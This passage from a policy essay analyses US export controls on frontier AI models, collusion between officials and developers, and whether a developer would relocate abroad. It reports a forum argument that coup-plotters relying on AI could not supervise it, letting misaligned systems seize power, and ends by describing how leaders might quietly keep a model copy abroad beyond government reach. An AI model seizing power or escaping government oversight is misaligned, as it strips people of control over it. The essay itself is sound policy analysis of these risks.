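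Congress could make collusion harder by requiring several departments to confirm a letter within days. One department could still act at once in an emergency, but it could not keep a rival's model off the market for long without persuading the others. This would not help when officials choose to do nothing, because there would be no letter to confirm. Someone outside the administration would then have to know about the move to challenge it. If developers had to report foreign copies of their best models to a congressional committee as well as to BIS, members of the opposing party would at least have a chance to object.

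It isn't clear that officials should have more control over access than companies do. The essay on Mythos calls Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders early access, a useful precedent, but warns that it lets a few private people decide who can use a strategically important technology and prepare for its dangers. When Commerce drew up its own list of trusted partners in June, it gave that decision to a few officials instead. If those officials and the company's leaders are allies, the public gains nothing from the change. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, which would help in either case. Export controls usually do the opposite by reducing the number of people with access.

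In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader disputed the idea that a human takeover would reduce the chance of an AI takeover as much as it would reduce the chance of no takeover. The reader argued that people who attempt a coup have to trust AI systems to carry it out and cannot easily have humans supervise those systems at the same time. This would make it very easy, in the reader's view, for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those of their users, to seize power. The reader did allow that alignment would seem to be working if AI systems took over a country and handed power back to the person who had asked for it.

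If this objection is right, a group's good intentions would do little to reduce the danger. A small company abroad would have few staff to check its systems, and it might have left partly to avoid outside evaluators. Officials who trusted the group's leaders might see no reason to stop them, even though the danger would come from the systems.

Collusion matters less for relocation than it first appears, because a group whose allies run the US government has little reason to leave. It is more likely to leave when officials are hostile, and those officials would use their discretion to block the move. The exception is a group that expects its alliance to end soon. Leaders who feared the next election might move their model and chips abroad while friendly officials were still in office, before a new administration could stop them.

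### Would a group want to leave?

Most groups would lose a lot by leaving. An American developer's chips are mostly in the United States, and its engineers live there with their families. Its investors expect it to keep selling to American companies and the US government, but it could hardly count on government contracts if it left against the government's wishes.

The export rules also give developers a commercial reason to stay American. A developer that moves its headquarters to Zurich loses the exemption for American companies that want chips in Malaysia and four other countries.

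A group that wants political power in the United States has even less reason to move abroad. *AI-enabled coups* describes routes to power that mostly work through institutions, for example through AI systems that an army or a government comes to depend on. A company in San Francisco is much better placed to sell such systems to the Pentagon than one in Zurich.

Leaving makes more sense for people who want to escape the government than for people who want to control it. Those trying to escape might fear prosecution, object to safety rules or worry that officials will switch off their product again. The June order also gave developers a commercial motive, since foreign customers may prefer a supplier that Washington cannot suddenly shut down. These groups would still have to weigh the benefits of leaving against the loss of staff and chips, and the risk that the US government would cut off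 their supplies.

Leaders who are unsure about relocating could stay in the United States and store a copy of the model at the company's own data center abroad. They would keep all the advantages of being American, and the copy would attract little notice because such copies usually serve ordinary business purposes. It would become important only if the leaders later came into conflict with the US government, and by then officials could no longer stop the transfer.
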